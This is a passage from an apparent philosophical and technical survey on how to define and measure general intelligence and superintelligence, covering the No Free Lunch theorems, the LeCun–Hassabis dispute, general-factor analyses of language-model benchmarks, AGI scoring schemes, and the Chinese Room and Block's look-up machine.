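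The third test is a problem for SAI too. A tester who wants to measure speed of adaptation has to choose the tasks, and the list of tasks humans can do is at least as long as the list of economically valuable ones. If one system learns languages in an hour and surgery in a year, while another takes a month over each, their ranking depends on how much each skill counts. The definition limits tasks outside the human range to those with "utility", but Goldfeder and colleagues leave that word undefined and say that the choice of meaning is largely separate from their argument. Because the definition doesn't settle which tasks matter, a tester can't use it to decide which of the two systems is ahead.

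### The No Free Lunch theorems

Goldfeder and colleagues base their claim that true generality is infeasible on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which they take to mean that no single learning algorithm or optimisation strategy works best for every problem. Several theorems go by this name, and the blog post *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) says that the versions people commonly cite are not true.

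*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) deals with learning from examples, in which a learner sees some inputs with their correct labels and has to predict the labels of inputs it has not seen. Suppose there are three inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and the learner sees the labels of the first two. If those are 0 and then 1, only two of the eight possible labellings fit, 010 and 011. They disagree about the third input, so any guess is right for one and wrong for the other. The same happens after any other pair of labels, so every learner's accuracy on the third input averages 50 per cent over the eight labellings.

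Take two very simple learners. Copy guesses that the third label will match the second, and Flip guesses that it won't.

| Labels of the three inputs | Copy | Flip | Equal weights | Weights favouring constant labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | right | wrong | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 001 | wrong | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 010 | wrong | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 011 | right | wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 100 | right | wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 |
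| 101 | wrong | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 110 | wrong | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 111 | right | wrong | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| **Average score of Copy** | | | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **Average score of Flip** | | | 1/2 | 1/3 |

With equal weights, the two learners tie, as the theorem requires. More elaborate learners do no better. For example, a scientist might choose between learning methods by cross-validation, which means hiding part of the data, testing each method on the hidden part and keeping the most accurate. Averaged over all possible labellings, a scientist who kept the least accurate method would predict unseen cases just as well.

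*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved a parallel result about search, in which an algorithm tries options one at a time to find the best. If each of three closed boxes may or may not hold a coin, there are eight possible arrangements. A searcher may open two boxes, and may choose the second after seeing inside the first. Every strategy finds at least one coin in six of the eight arrangements, because the first box holds a coin in four of them, and the second holds one in half of the remaining four. Wolpert and Macready proved that all searches that never try the same option twice perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. A method that climbs towards higher values therefore finds high values no more often than one that goes downhill.

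Goldfeder and colleagues cite only the 1997 result on search, although most of their argument concerns learning. This matters little, because the theorems for search and learning have the same form. A more serious problem is that they then restate the theorem as a different argument, about energy. They argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, so a specialist will beat it. But Wolpert and Macready count how many options an algorithm has tried and deliberately ignore the computing it needs to choose them. Their theorem also gives specialists no advantage, because averaged over all problems, a program for folding proteins does exactly as well as one that guesses at random.

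The energy argument therefore has to stand on its own, and it works only if the tasks have little in common. There are infinitely many pairs of whole numbers to add, yet a child learns one method for all of them. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure. They point out that it can also do harm when the tasks require conflicting changes to the same weights, which engineers call negative transfer. How often each happens is an empirical question.

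### What the average leaves out

The theorems give every possible problem the same weight. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that this assumes the training data are no evidence about the unseen labels. If that were true, nobody could learn anything. The last column of the table shows the results without this assumption. If the two constant labellings are three times as likely as each of the others, Copy is right two-thirds of the time and Flip one-third.

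Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the equal weighting as a tool for proving things about other weightings, not as a claim about the world. The theorems show that an algorithm can do well only by being "aligned" with the problems it meets. He also warns that it isn't enough to reply that real problems are not uniform. If the likeliest labellings were 001 and 110, Flip would win by the margin that Copy has in the table. For each set of weights that favours one learner, there is another that favours its rival, so a defender of general learning must show that the world has the kind of regularities that general learners exploit.

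In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tried to show that real data are not a random draw from all possible data. At most one random string in 512 can be compressed by ten bits or more. But when the researchers used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, the labels of most datasets shrank by far more than chance would allow, even with the size of the network counted as part of the compressed file.

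Goldblum and colleagues also had to show that the regularities are similar from one field to another. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, rearranged the numbers into pictures, and used them to train networks designed for computer vision. The tables had none of the spatial structure that such networks exploit, yet the networks learned to predict the labels, and Goldblum and colleagues could prove limits on their expected error on new cases. GPT-3, an early large language model, gave higher probability to number sequences with simple rules, and larger versions showed this preference more strongly. Even language models with random weights, before any training, preferred simpler sequences. These results suggest that the same preference for simplicity is useful in many fields.

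Wolpert replies to such arguments that a preference for short descriptions is itself an assumption about which problems are likely, so it is consistent with his theorems. He is right, but the need for such an assumption is David Hume's problem of induction, that past regularities don't guarantee future ones, and it applies to specialized systems as much as to general ones. Nothing guarantees that the next protein given to AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, will resemble the ones in its training data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, add that the theorems treat a learning algorithm as working from data alone, whereas many standard algorithms also take a model, a set of assumptions that the user can change for each application. One general method may then serve many fields, with different assumptions in each.

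None of this refutes the claim that a specialist will beat a generalist at the specialist's own task. Goldblum and colleagues show that one type of network can learn many subjects, usually with separate training for each. This is compatible with the position of Goldfeder and colleagues, who are mostly talking about a single trained system. Their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not also fold our laundry. AlphaFold supports the slogan, since its designers concentrated on a single scientific task and made large gains in accuracy.

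But Goldfeder and colleagues allow an exception that weakens the slogan. They write that a combined system might match the protein specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for instance by sending each query to a part of the network that handles that kind of work. Some large language models already do this. From the outside, such a system would be one program that does many things well, which is what most people mean by "general".

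### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, LeCun said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and that the apparent generality of human intelligence is an illusion. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis.

Hassabis accepted part of the No Free Lunch argument, writing that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it is learning. By generality he meant that the architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, as a Turing machine can in principle run any program. He described human brains and AI foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) as approximate Turing machines. He found it remarkable that people invented chess, science and the 747 using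 brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) deny the confusion. They distinguish acting well in all computable environments from being able to adapt to any computable task, and say that humans can do neither. They think it is far from obvious that brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines. Even if brains are, they argue, real brains have finite memory, time and attention, and can represent only "an infinitesimal fraction" of the possible functions.

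Hassabis's criterion is too easy to meet in one respect. A laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, and nobody calls it intelligent for that reason. Learning requires finding the right program from data, which is different from running any program that someone supplies. Hassabis does speak of learning, but he adds "given enough time and memory", and the dispute is largely about what a system can learn when both are limited. His point about invention is better evidence, because it concerns what people with ordinary brains have done.

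Fortune (2026) reported from the World Economic Forum at Davos in January that Hassabis and LeCun both said large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. A few months later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, Hassabis thought AGI was possible within five years, and LeCun held that current language models are not intelligent because he sees intelligence as the ability to solve new problems without prior training.

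### Whether the count matters

The claim about infinitesimal fractions is true. Consider a grid of 64 squares, each black or white. It can show 2^64 different pictures, about 18 billion billion. A rule that sorts the pictures into two groups gives each picture a yes or a no, so there are 2^(2^64) such rules. A machine would need 2^64 bits of memory, or about 2.3 billion gigabytes, to be able to store any one of them. With 100 fewer bits, it could store fewer than one in 10^30 of the rules.

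By this measure, even a machine with almost all the memory it needs covers practically nothing. A mouse, a person and any superintelligence that anyone could build would all cover a vanishing share, so a tiny share is not evidence that people are narrow in a way that some other system might not be.

The rules that make up most of the count are also of no use to anyone. Nearly all of them are long lists of arbitrary answers, and specifying one means writing out the whole list. The tasks people care about can be conveyed with far less. "Does the picture contain a closed loop?" takes one line to state. Recognising a tumour takes many examples, but vastly fewer than 18 billion billion. Anyone who sets a task has to convey it somehow, in words, examples or rewards, and that already excludes almost everything in the count. Goldfeder and colleagues exclude it too when they limit SAI to tasks with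 utility.

A better argument for human narrowness would use the many problems that are useful and easy to describe but that people solve badly. LeCun mentions planning routes and solving equations. Goldfeder and colleagues mention statistical inference with many variables, and cite proofs that planning, even in simplified artificial worlds, can require impractical amounts of computing in the worst case. An agent that restricts itself to certain environments and goals can avoid some of those cases. These examples suggest that people have some useful abilities and lack others, which is a more modest and better supported claim than that generality is a myth.

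Some of the patches depend on whether tools count. A person cannot echolocate as a bat does, but people have built sonar. The Carlsen example stands if "human" means an unaided brain, but not if it includes the machines people have designed, because humans with those machines play chess superbly.

### What is left of superintelligence

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms humans in virtually all domains. This definition doesn't assume that humans are general, so evidence that they are specialised doesn't contradict it. If anything, human specialisation makes the definition easier to satisfy, because it leaves more room to outperform humans. The Carlsen example even presupposes that chess skill extends well beyond the human maximum.

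LeCun himself expects machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent", according to a commenter who quotes him in the LessWrong discussion *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*. The commenter observes that this would meet most people's definition of AGI. SAI is similarly ambitious, as it describes a system that could learn to outdo people at anything they can do, and at useful things they can't. Such a system would be more alarming or more welcome than many of those that the rejected definitions describe.

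The one real difference between SAI and Bostrom's superintelligence is that Bostrom's definition concerns how well a system performs, while SAI concerns what it can learn. Suppose an SAI takes a week to overtake the best humans in any field but loses its old skills as it acquires new ones. It would never exceed people in more than a few fields at a time. Ten thousand copies, each trained for a different occupation, would together exceed people in nearly all fields. Whether those copies amount to a superintelligence depends on whether a collective counts. It does for Genewein and colleagues, but not under Bostrom's 1998 definition.

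If Goldfeder and colleagues are right, a superintelligence would be a set of specialists, perhaps inside one program, and each would need its own training. A machine that surpassed every mathematician might still be mediocre at running a company, so a forecast that it would soon run companies better than people do would need evidence about that skill in particular.

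## The case that intelligence has no single scale

A forecaster who wants separate evidence about each skill does not treat intelligence as one quantity. Some philosophers go further and deny that anyone can rank all minds from less to more intelligent. If they are right, the question of whether a machine is more intelligent than a person sometimes has no answer, even if we know everything about the machine.

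### Savant systems and strange intelligence

People usually describe AI progress as moving from narrow programs, such as chess engines, to AGI at about the human level and then to superintelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) calls this the linear model, because it assumes that all intelligent beings can be placed, at least roughly, in order on one line. This assumption is compatible with any speed of progress. Good's "intelligence explosion" also relies on it, since plotting intelligence against time requires treating intelligence as a single quantity.

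Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider. Her forthcoming paper "The Global Brain Argument" uses "hyperintelligence" to cover both superintelligences and what she calls savant systems, which are superhuman at some things and far below people at others. She counts chatbots such as ChatGPT as savants because they are too versatile to be narrow programs and already surpass people in several ways, yet have struggled with tasks as basic as counting. She contrasts them with "strict AGI", a machine that behaves just like a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. Developers would have to weaken a chatbot's best skills to make it a strict AGI. Schneider therefore doubts that strict AGI has to come before superintelligence, and warns that people who wait for a humanlike machine as a sign that superintelligence is near could be unprepared.

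Someone could accept all of this and still place intelligence on a single scale. Climbers who take different paths to a summit all pass the three-quarter mark, and a machine with its own mix of strengths and weaknesses might likewise reach the human level overall. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark. They take intelligence to be the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. But there are a great many possible goals and environments, and no uniquely correct way to sort them into types and weight them. A system might score 3.56 on one model of intelligence and very differently on another that is about equally plausible.

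Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and artificial intelligence "strange". These words describe how much a mind resembles ours, not how good it is. A strange intelligence may combine brilliance with errors that few humans would make, even within one field. For example, changes to a picture that are too small for a person to notice can make an image-labeling program mislabel it. Critics have taken this as proof that such programs never learned what the labels mean, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that the programs were responding consistently to features that people cannot see. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody infers from those that people lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, the high IQ test scores of some language models are poor evidence about their other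 abilities.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will keep outperforming machines at some tasks as long as brains and machines work differently, so they consider AI savants much more likely than a true superintelligence. This prediction does not follow from the argument about scales, because a machine could have many separate abilities, work nothing like a brain, and still be better than people at every one of them.

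### Comparing without a scale

Suppose that three abilities are all that matter, and that a tester scores a human and two machines on each.

| | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| System A | 95 | 20 | 60 | 58.3 | 43 |
| System B | 60 | 55 | 55 | 56.7 | 56 |

System B beats the human on all three abilities, so its average is higher with any positive weights. System A's average is higher than the human's with equal weights but lower when ability 2 counts for 60 per cent. If the other two abilities share the remaining weight equally, A falls below the human once ability 2 counts for more than about 48 per cent. The ranking of A and B also reverses between the last two columns.

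Mathematicians call an ordering partial if it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. "Fits inside" is a partial ordering of boxes. A shoebox fits inside a crate, but a long flat box and a cube may each be the wrong shape to hold the other. "More intelligent than" is also a partial ordering if it means "better at every ability". By that definition, B is more intelligent than the human, but A is neither more nor less intelligent than the human.

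Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint about rival models applies to A, because some weights favour it and others don't. It doesn't apply to B, since no positive weights put B below the human. People can also settle more cases without agreeing on exact weights. If they agreed only that each ability deserves at least 30 per cent of the weight, A would average at least 54.5 and so beat the human on every weighting still allowed.

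The scoring scale for each ability is also arbitrary, like the weights. If the tester regrades ability 1 so that the old score of 95 becomes 55 and the human stays at 50, A still outscores the human on that ability, but A's equally weighted average drops to 45, below the human's. B keeps its advantage under any regrading that preserves the order of scores, because that advantage depends only on who does better at each ability.

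Superintelligence defined as superiority on every ability therefore needs no single scale. Bostrom's "greatly exceeds" requires some notion of distance within each ability, but no way to weigh one ability against another. His "virtually all" is a bigger problem because it requires counting abilities, and the way they are divided determines how much weight each gets. A beats the human on two abilities out of three, but if the tester splits ability 2 into ten subskills and A is weak at all ten, A wins on only two out of twelve.

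Calling a system "nearly superintelligent" does require a scale. Imagine a system C that scores 90, 45 and 90 and a system D that scores 60, 60 and 30. Each falls short of the human on one ability, C by 5 points and D by 20. C is closer only if 5 points of ability 2 are a smaller gap than 20 points of ability 3, and ranking systems within each ability cannot establish that. Claims that a system is halfway to superintelligence, or that one company is closer to it than another, rely on the same kind of comparison.

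### The general factor in people

The choice of weights would matter much less if abilities rose and fell together. They do so to a considerable extent among people, which is why psychologists can extract the general factor, g, from test scores. Charles Spearman reported the pattern in 1904 and proposed that a single "general intelligence" explained it. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reviews the debate that followed and applies its methods to language models.

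One standard way to extract the general factor is principal component analysis. The analyst puts all the tests on a common scale and looks for the weighted sum of scores that varies most from person to person. This sum is the first principal component, and its share of the total variance shows how well one number can stand in for the whole set of scores. In the simplest case, where each of K tests correlates with every other to the same degree r, the share is

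share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If five tests are unrelated (r = 0), the first principal component accounts for 20 per cent of their total variance, no more than a single test does. The share rises to 52 per cent if every pair of tests correlates at r = 0.4, and to 100 per cent at r = 1. For human tests, it is typically 40 to 60 per cent.

Krakauer calls this regularity psychometric g, and the disputed cause behind it psychological g. Spearman suggested that the cause was a "mental energy", and Arthur Jensen suggested processing speed or the efficiency of neurons. Krakauer notes, as evidence for a cause, that general factors from separately designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95 with one another. The factor also predicts job performance, education and health, and there is some evidence for a similar factor in mice.

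Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the pattern could arise without any general capacity. If the mind consisted of 1,000 small, unrelated abilities and each test drew on 500 of them at random, two tests would share about 250, and their scores would correlate at about 0.5. The first component of five such tests would account for 60 per cent of the variance, which matches the top of the human range, even though the model contains no general ability. Other theorists think that abilities help each other grow during childhood. For example, a large vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading enlarges the vocabulary. A third explanation is that many tests draw on overlapping mental processes, such as attention.

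These accounts all fit the correlations but have different implications for machines. If the human pattern comes from childhood development, or from the particular processes that human brains reuse, it gives no reason to expect a machine's abilities to improve together.

### A general factor in language models

Krakauer treated language models as the test-takers and used benchmarks, the standard problem sets developers use to compare models, as the tests. He collected results on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. His main analysis used the 19 models with results on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance, far more than in people.

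Some of this comes from the models' release dates. Newer models are better at almost everything, and that alone makes scores correlate, just as height correlates with vocabulary among children of different ages. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only how far each model stood above or below it. The share fell to 77 per cent, but all the correlations remained positive and the general factor was still far stronger than in randomly shuffled data. In earlier work with 591 models, Ilić and Gignac found a share of about 66 per cent. They thought it reflected acquired knowledge and skill more than intelligence.

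The "fall" in Krakauer's title appears when he divides the models by release date and uses four benchmarks, leaving out graduate-level science.

| Release dates | Models | Share of variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers at first took the same approach, training larger models on more text, and then diverged. Some specialised in programming, some gave their models tools, and some trained them to reason at length before answering. This is plausible, but it rests on very few models. He also suspects that a second factor has emerged that separates deep reasoning from broad recall, though he calls it only suggestive. A standard check against shuffled data did not confirm a second factor in any group he could test, and a group of four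 models was too small for the check to work.

He also subtracted the general factor from the five core benchmarks. Seven of the ten correlations became negative, with an average of −0.24 across all ten, and he concludes that models gain on one dimension at the expense of another. But most of that average comes from the subtraction itself. After a model's overall level is subtracted, scores above that level on some tests must be balanced by scores below it on others. With five tests that count almost equally toward the general factor, the remaining correlations have to average about −0.25 whether or not there are real trade-offs.

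Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), which suggests two clusters of skill. But when Krakauer removed only the effect of dates, even the least related pair, school arithmetic and graduate-level science, correlated at 0.47, so models that were good at one for their time tended to be good at the other.

A strong general factor among models is compatible with strange intelligence, because factor analysis measures only how models differ from one another. If every model fails at some ability, their scores on it do not vary and cannot weaken the factor. Models that all excel at some tasks and fail at the same others could therefore be ranked perfectly from worst to best, even if none of them could be ranked against a person.

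### One score for each model

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts the general factor to practical use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from 41 benchmarks into one score per model. The best models eventually get nearly everything right on any given benchmark, so no single benchmark can compare models released years apart. Epoch AI borrows its solution, item response theory, from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. Each model gets a capability, C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. The expected score is then

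expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

On Epoch AI's index, a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The effect of extra points varies by benchmark. If ten more points triple the odds of success, they raise the expected score from 50 to 75 per cent, and another ten raise it to 90. Equal steps on the index are equal amounts of capability only in the sense that they multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. Epoch AI anchors the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius fixed a temperature scale by the freezing and boiling points of water.

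The formula makes the strong assumption that a model with a higher C has a higher expected score on every benchmark. Systems A and B in the example would violate this assumption because each is better at something, so the method would have to treat part of their profiles as noise. Epoch AI justifies the assumption on the grounds that models tend to improve on many benchmarks at once. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single dimension dominates the data, but also describes a leftover pattern called "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models.

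The simplification works well for tracking models over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, reports a linear rise in capability even though the method uses no information about release dates. According to Epoch AI's later figures, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models trained to reason at length. The index is less useful for close comparisons. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162.5, with a 90 per cent interval of 159.3 to 165.8, and the scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both fall inside that interval. The intervals also leave out any uncertainty about whether a single scale is enough, because they measure only uncertainty about a model's position on that scale.

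The index would fit the data much less well if it included people. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, while others are hard for nearly everyone but easy for a good model, so no single difficulty rating would suit both groups. The index can therefore show that one model is well ahead of another, but not how far either is from superintelligence.

### Averaging ten abilities

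*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its cognitive abilities and its skill at each. The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of factor analysis. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory beneath it, and many narrow skills at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt human tests of ten broad abilities, give each a weight of 10 per cent and add up the results, so that 100 per cent means AGI.

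| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (per cent)** | **27** | **57** |

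Both models scored zero for memory storage, meaning that neither could keep what it learned from one session to the next. Users work around this by giving a model long documents each time, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such workarounds can create an illusion of generality. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits the whole. Adding up the scores conflicts with this comparison, because a sum lets strength in mathematics make up for a missing memory. They acknowledge that a system could score 90 per cent with no long-term memory, so they recommend publishing the whole profile and describe equal weights as one of many reasonable choices.

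Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the way of averaging so that strengths compensate less for weaknesses. He uses the generalised mean, which for n scores s₁ to sₙ is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1, M(p) is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. M(p) approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and equals the harmonic mean at p = −1. System A in the earlier example has an ordinary average of 58.3, a geometric mean of 48.5 and a harmonic mean of 38.9, so it falls below the human's 50 on the last two even with equal weights. System B stays between 56 and 57 on all three. Fourati's final measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

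| Way of averaging | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| **Fourati's coherence measure** | **7%** | **24%** |

(Fourati takes GPT-5's ordinary average to be 58 per cent, one point above the figure Hendrycks and colleagues now give.)

The stricter measure also depends on an arbitrary choice. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one-millionth of the human level. If he had used one-hundredth, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about 39 per cent rather than 16. He also imagines a version of GPT-5 whose memory storage score rises from zero to 30 per cent of the human level. This adds 3 points to the ordinary average but raises the geometric mean from 16 to about 55 per cent. Because one weakness can change the geometric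 mean so much, the measure is useful for finding that weakness but is a poor guide to how much work remains.

Fourati supports the lower figure by noting that it is closer to GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, though two percentages on different tests can easily agree by chance. The result also depends on the choice of tests, as well as the averaging. When he applied the measure to 17 ordinary benchmarks, another model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 67 per cent. He concludes that no single number, including his own, can fully capture general intelligence.

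Neither measure extends to superintelligence, because both cap each ability at the human level. A machine that matched an educated adult at mathematics and one that outdid every living mathematician would both get 10 out of 10. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately, in Bostrom's words. The profiles are also out of date, since several models from 2026 score more than ten points above GPT-5 on the Epoch index.

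The definition of AGI can be applied without averaging scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reads it as requiring parity with an educated adult across the whole profile, so a system with one serious gap fails. On that reading, GPT-5 was not an AGI, no matter how one weights the ten abilities. Weights and averaging rules matter only for calculating how close it came, such as 57 or 24 per cent of the way.

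## Whether intelligence requires a mind

All of these scores measure performance. Hendrycks and colleagues would call a machine an AGI if it matched an educated adult on all ten of the abilities they list, however it arrived at its answers. Many philosophers think that performance is only a sign of intelligence. Some hold that an intelligent system must understand what it is doing and have thoughts that are about something, a property they call intentionality. Others hold that it must be a living thing with needs of its own.

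### The Chinese Room

The best-known argument that performance is not enough comes from Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written a program that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. People who hear this will say he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions it. Schank's program could answer such questions because it contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called "strong AI" claimed that such a program literally understood the stories.

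Searle imagines doing the program's job himself. He knows no Chinese, and he sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for which symbols to hand out in response to which others. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call one batch "a story", another "questions", and the symbols he hands back "answers", but he doesn't know this. Once the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of the story.

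Searle argues that running a program isn't enough for understanding Chinese, because he could run it himself by following its rules and still not understand Chinese. He could follow any other program's rules without understanding too, so he concludes that no program is enough by itself. In his terms, a program has syntax (rules for handling symbols) but no semantics (meanings for the symbols).

According to the "systems reply", the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. The system would then be a part of him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle also rejects the objection that the man would now have a second subsystem in his head that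 does understand it. He says this subsystem would know only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle", whereas the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers. He adds that if a program with inputs and outputs were enough for understanding, the stomach would understand things too, since one can also describe digestion as information processing.

The memorised version of the Chinese room proves less than Searle thinks. Suppose a man memorises a chess program as arithmetic on long numbers, and nobody tells him that it has anything to do with chess. The numbers he announces would still be excellent chess moves. Likewise, the man's ignorance of Chinese shows only that he doesn't understand it, which the systems reply had already granted. Searle could answer that understanding, unlike playing chess well, takes more than producing good outputs, but that is the point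 in dispute. His opponents can't settle it either, because their only evidence that the system understands is its answers, and Searle designed the example to challenge that kind of evidence.

Other critics proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle replies that some of the symbols he receives could come from the camera, and some of those he hands out could drive the motors, without his knowing it. He thinks simulating every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain would also fail. He pictures a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and says neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. The simulation would copy the pattern of firing but not the brain's causal powers, which he believes produce understanding.

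Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines, and he thinks an artificial machine with the same causal powers would think too. Whether other materials could have those powers is an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. He also puts no limit on what a program can do, since he assumes that the answers from his room are perfect. If he is right, a computer might one day argue better than any philosopher without understanding what it says.

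### Block's look-up machine

Searle's conclusion covers every possible program. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued more narrowly that at least one program could converse perfectly and have no intelligence at all. He began with Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block thought judges were too easy to fool, so he replaced the test with a stricter definition, under which a system has conversational intelligence if it can reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

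Block then described a machine that meets the definition. English has a finite number of words, so there are only finitely many conversations that people could type in an hour. A huge team of programmers writes down every conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say, and the machine stores the list. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the judge's second remark, it looks for conversations that begin with the three lines so far, and so on for an hour. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever thing it prints.

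Block compares his machine to a chess player named Jones who plays two grandmasters at once, one as black and the other as white. Jones copies the first grandmaster's opening move in his game against the second, copies the second's reply in his game against the first, and so on. Anyone watching one board would take him for a genius. Someone watching both might become suspicious, because whenever Jones wins one game he loses the other, so he always scores one point out of two. Block's machine produces no such pattern, so no conversation within the time limit could expose it.

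Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, but he does not require the system to work as people do. He would still call Martians intelligent if they behaved like us but had very different psychological mechanisms. He says the same of a machine whose designers gave it general methods of learning and solving problems, because what it then worked out would be its own achievement. His argument therefore rules out far fewer machines than Searle's.

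Nobody could build the look-up machine. If the judge had only 1,000 possible remarks at each of 30 turns, the list would need 1,000^30, or 10^90, branches, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80). The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, says the machine's size doesn't matter, because the example only has to show that perfect behaviour without intelligence is conceivable. That is enough to refute a definition of intelligence in terms of behaviour, but it is a weaker objection to the ordinary practice of judging intelligence by behaviour, since any system small enough to exist must produce its replies by some means other than look-up.

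Current language models are not look-up tables in Block's sense. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible twenty-token passages. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^60 made sense, 10^34 would be left. A model with ten trillion weights has only 10^13 numbers, so it cannot store a separate entry for each passage and has to calculate its probabilities by procedures that many passages share.

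Those procedures might still be shallow. Critics often say that language models only interpolate, meaning that they blend examples close to the input. In the comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a commenter who has written reviews of the field with Millière replies that this description is hard to apply. A text is a point in a space with very many dimensions, where almost any new input lies outside the region that the examples cover, so nearly everything a model does with new text counts as extrapolation. The commenter thinks it is more useful to ask whether models contain identifiable algorithms, or world models that they use to produce their answers.

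### Minds as complex systems

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restate an argument from their 2022 book that human-level machine intelligence is impossible. They are materialists. Unlike Searle, they expect machines to fail at the tasks themselves.

Landgrebe and Smith start from the premise that computers run algorithms, and that algorithms implement mathematical models. Equations can capture the behaviour of some systems, which they call logic systems. Organisms are complex systems, which exchange energy with their surroundings, evolve, and behave differently in different contexts. Mathematicians can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social environment, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no program can reproduce it, however fast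 the computer.

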